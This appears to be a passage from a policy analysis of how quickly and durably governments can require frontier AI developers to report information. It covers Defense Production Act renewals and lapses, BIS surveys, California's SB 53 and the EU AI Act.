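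Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. It also counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. A pending bill would extend the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

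A short lapse of the Defense Production Act might not affect reporting. The U.S. Code gives the president the power in section 705 while the act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". If the act expired on December 11, 2026, the power would seem to last until December 2028. Other powers have no such extension. During the 2025 lapse, agencies couldn't issue new contracts with priority ratings, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

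A company could counter that the two-year extension expires with the rest of section 705, because the expiry clause covers that section too. But that reading would leave the words about two years with no effect, which courts try to avoid. No court is known to have decided the point, so a cautious official would send a survey before the act expired.

Officials know the largest developers, so they would know where to send a first survey. In November 2026 BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing, according to Newsroom America, so the program still runs and can handle far more than the 15 companies BIS expected at most for AI. It is harder to find companies that officials have never heard of. They may not know about a start-up that rents chips for its first very large run, and a government that already knows about every such company has less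 need of a reporting requirement.

How long a report takes to prepare depends on what the government asks for. An EU notice requires a compute estimate and an explanation of the method, which a developer can prepare in a day or two. The 2023 order also called for red-team results, security measures and plans, and BIS estimated that such reports would have taken each company hundreds of hours a year. A government that wants reports quickly could ask for the compute figure and planned dates first, then send the longer questions once it had people ready to read the answers. The survey is only weak evidence that a government can ask for everything at once, because nobody outside the government knows how complete the answers were.

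The evidence on compliance is the weakest. Officials have said that companies replied, but not what share of those BIS contacted did so. The likely recipients were also unusually cooperative, since several had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. No company is known to have refused, so the response to a refusal is untested. A lawsuit over whether AI surveys serve national defense could easily last longer than three months.

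Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion needs correcting, because the 88 days cover only the time BIS took to send its questions. If companies had 30 days to reply, as in the draft rule, the first answers would have been due on day 118, and a round of corrections could have taken BIS past day 130. About four months is therefore a reasonable target for getting useful information from a first survey, if a government has the necessary power and a list of willing companies. We can't tell from this survey how long a standing reporting requirement takes to put in place, because BIS never completed one.

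California provides better evidence on that question. SB 53's continuing duties took effect 94 days after it was signed, and large companies had frameworks online by then. But legislators had already debated the subject over two bills, and many of the companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily. The duties that required a new government channel have a much weaker record. More than 11 months after they began, there is no official count of filings.

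### Speed against durability

Biden created the federal scheme by executive order, and Trump ended it the same way 448 days later. A president can issue such an order quickly because it doesn't need anyone else's agreement, which also lets a successor reverse it. Stanford HAI notes that the Trump administration also rescinded the budget office's companion memorandum on how agencies should govern their own use of AI.

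The EU's AI Act took 37 months to go from first draft to final approval, but it has proved harder to change. To postpone some of the high-risk rules, the Commission needed a new law, which Parliament and Council took about eight months to adopt. That law left the notification duty unchanged. Abolishing the duty would require the agreement of the same institutions.

There is less evidence that California's SB 53 will last. On December 5, 2026, it was 432 days old, slightly younger than Biden's order was when Trump revoked it. Its prospects look good because Newsom's administration wants to strengthen it and, as the American Enterprise Institute reports, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. But a single federal statute could override all three.

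Mistakes in a long-lived law can also be hard to correct. California can't widen its narrow definition of a reportable incident without passing another law, whereas BIS could have changed the questions in its next survey within weeks. A statute can go unenforced, too. The diffusion rule stayed on the books although nobody applied it, and a future attorney general of California could likewise fail to enforce SB 53.

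Governments can use a fast measure while working on a lasting one. The Biden administration tried this by following its survey with a rule, but both depended on the same president, so both ended after the election. It would have been safer to repeat the survey every few months while asking Congress to write the reporting requirement into law. Congress might well have refused, given the opposition to Biden's order, but the surveys would still have provided information until January 2025 and would have cost little.

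Congress regularly renews the Defense Production Act and could add such a duty when it does. Companies would then have to report under any president, although officials would still decide how strictly to enforce the duty. Congress would also have to exempt the new provision from the act's expiry date. Otherwise the duty could lapse whenever Congress missed a renewal deadline, as it did for about two months in 2025.
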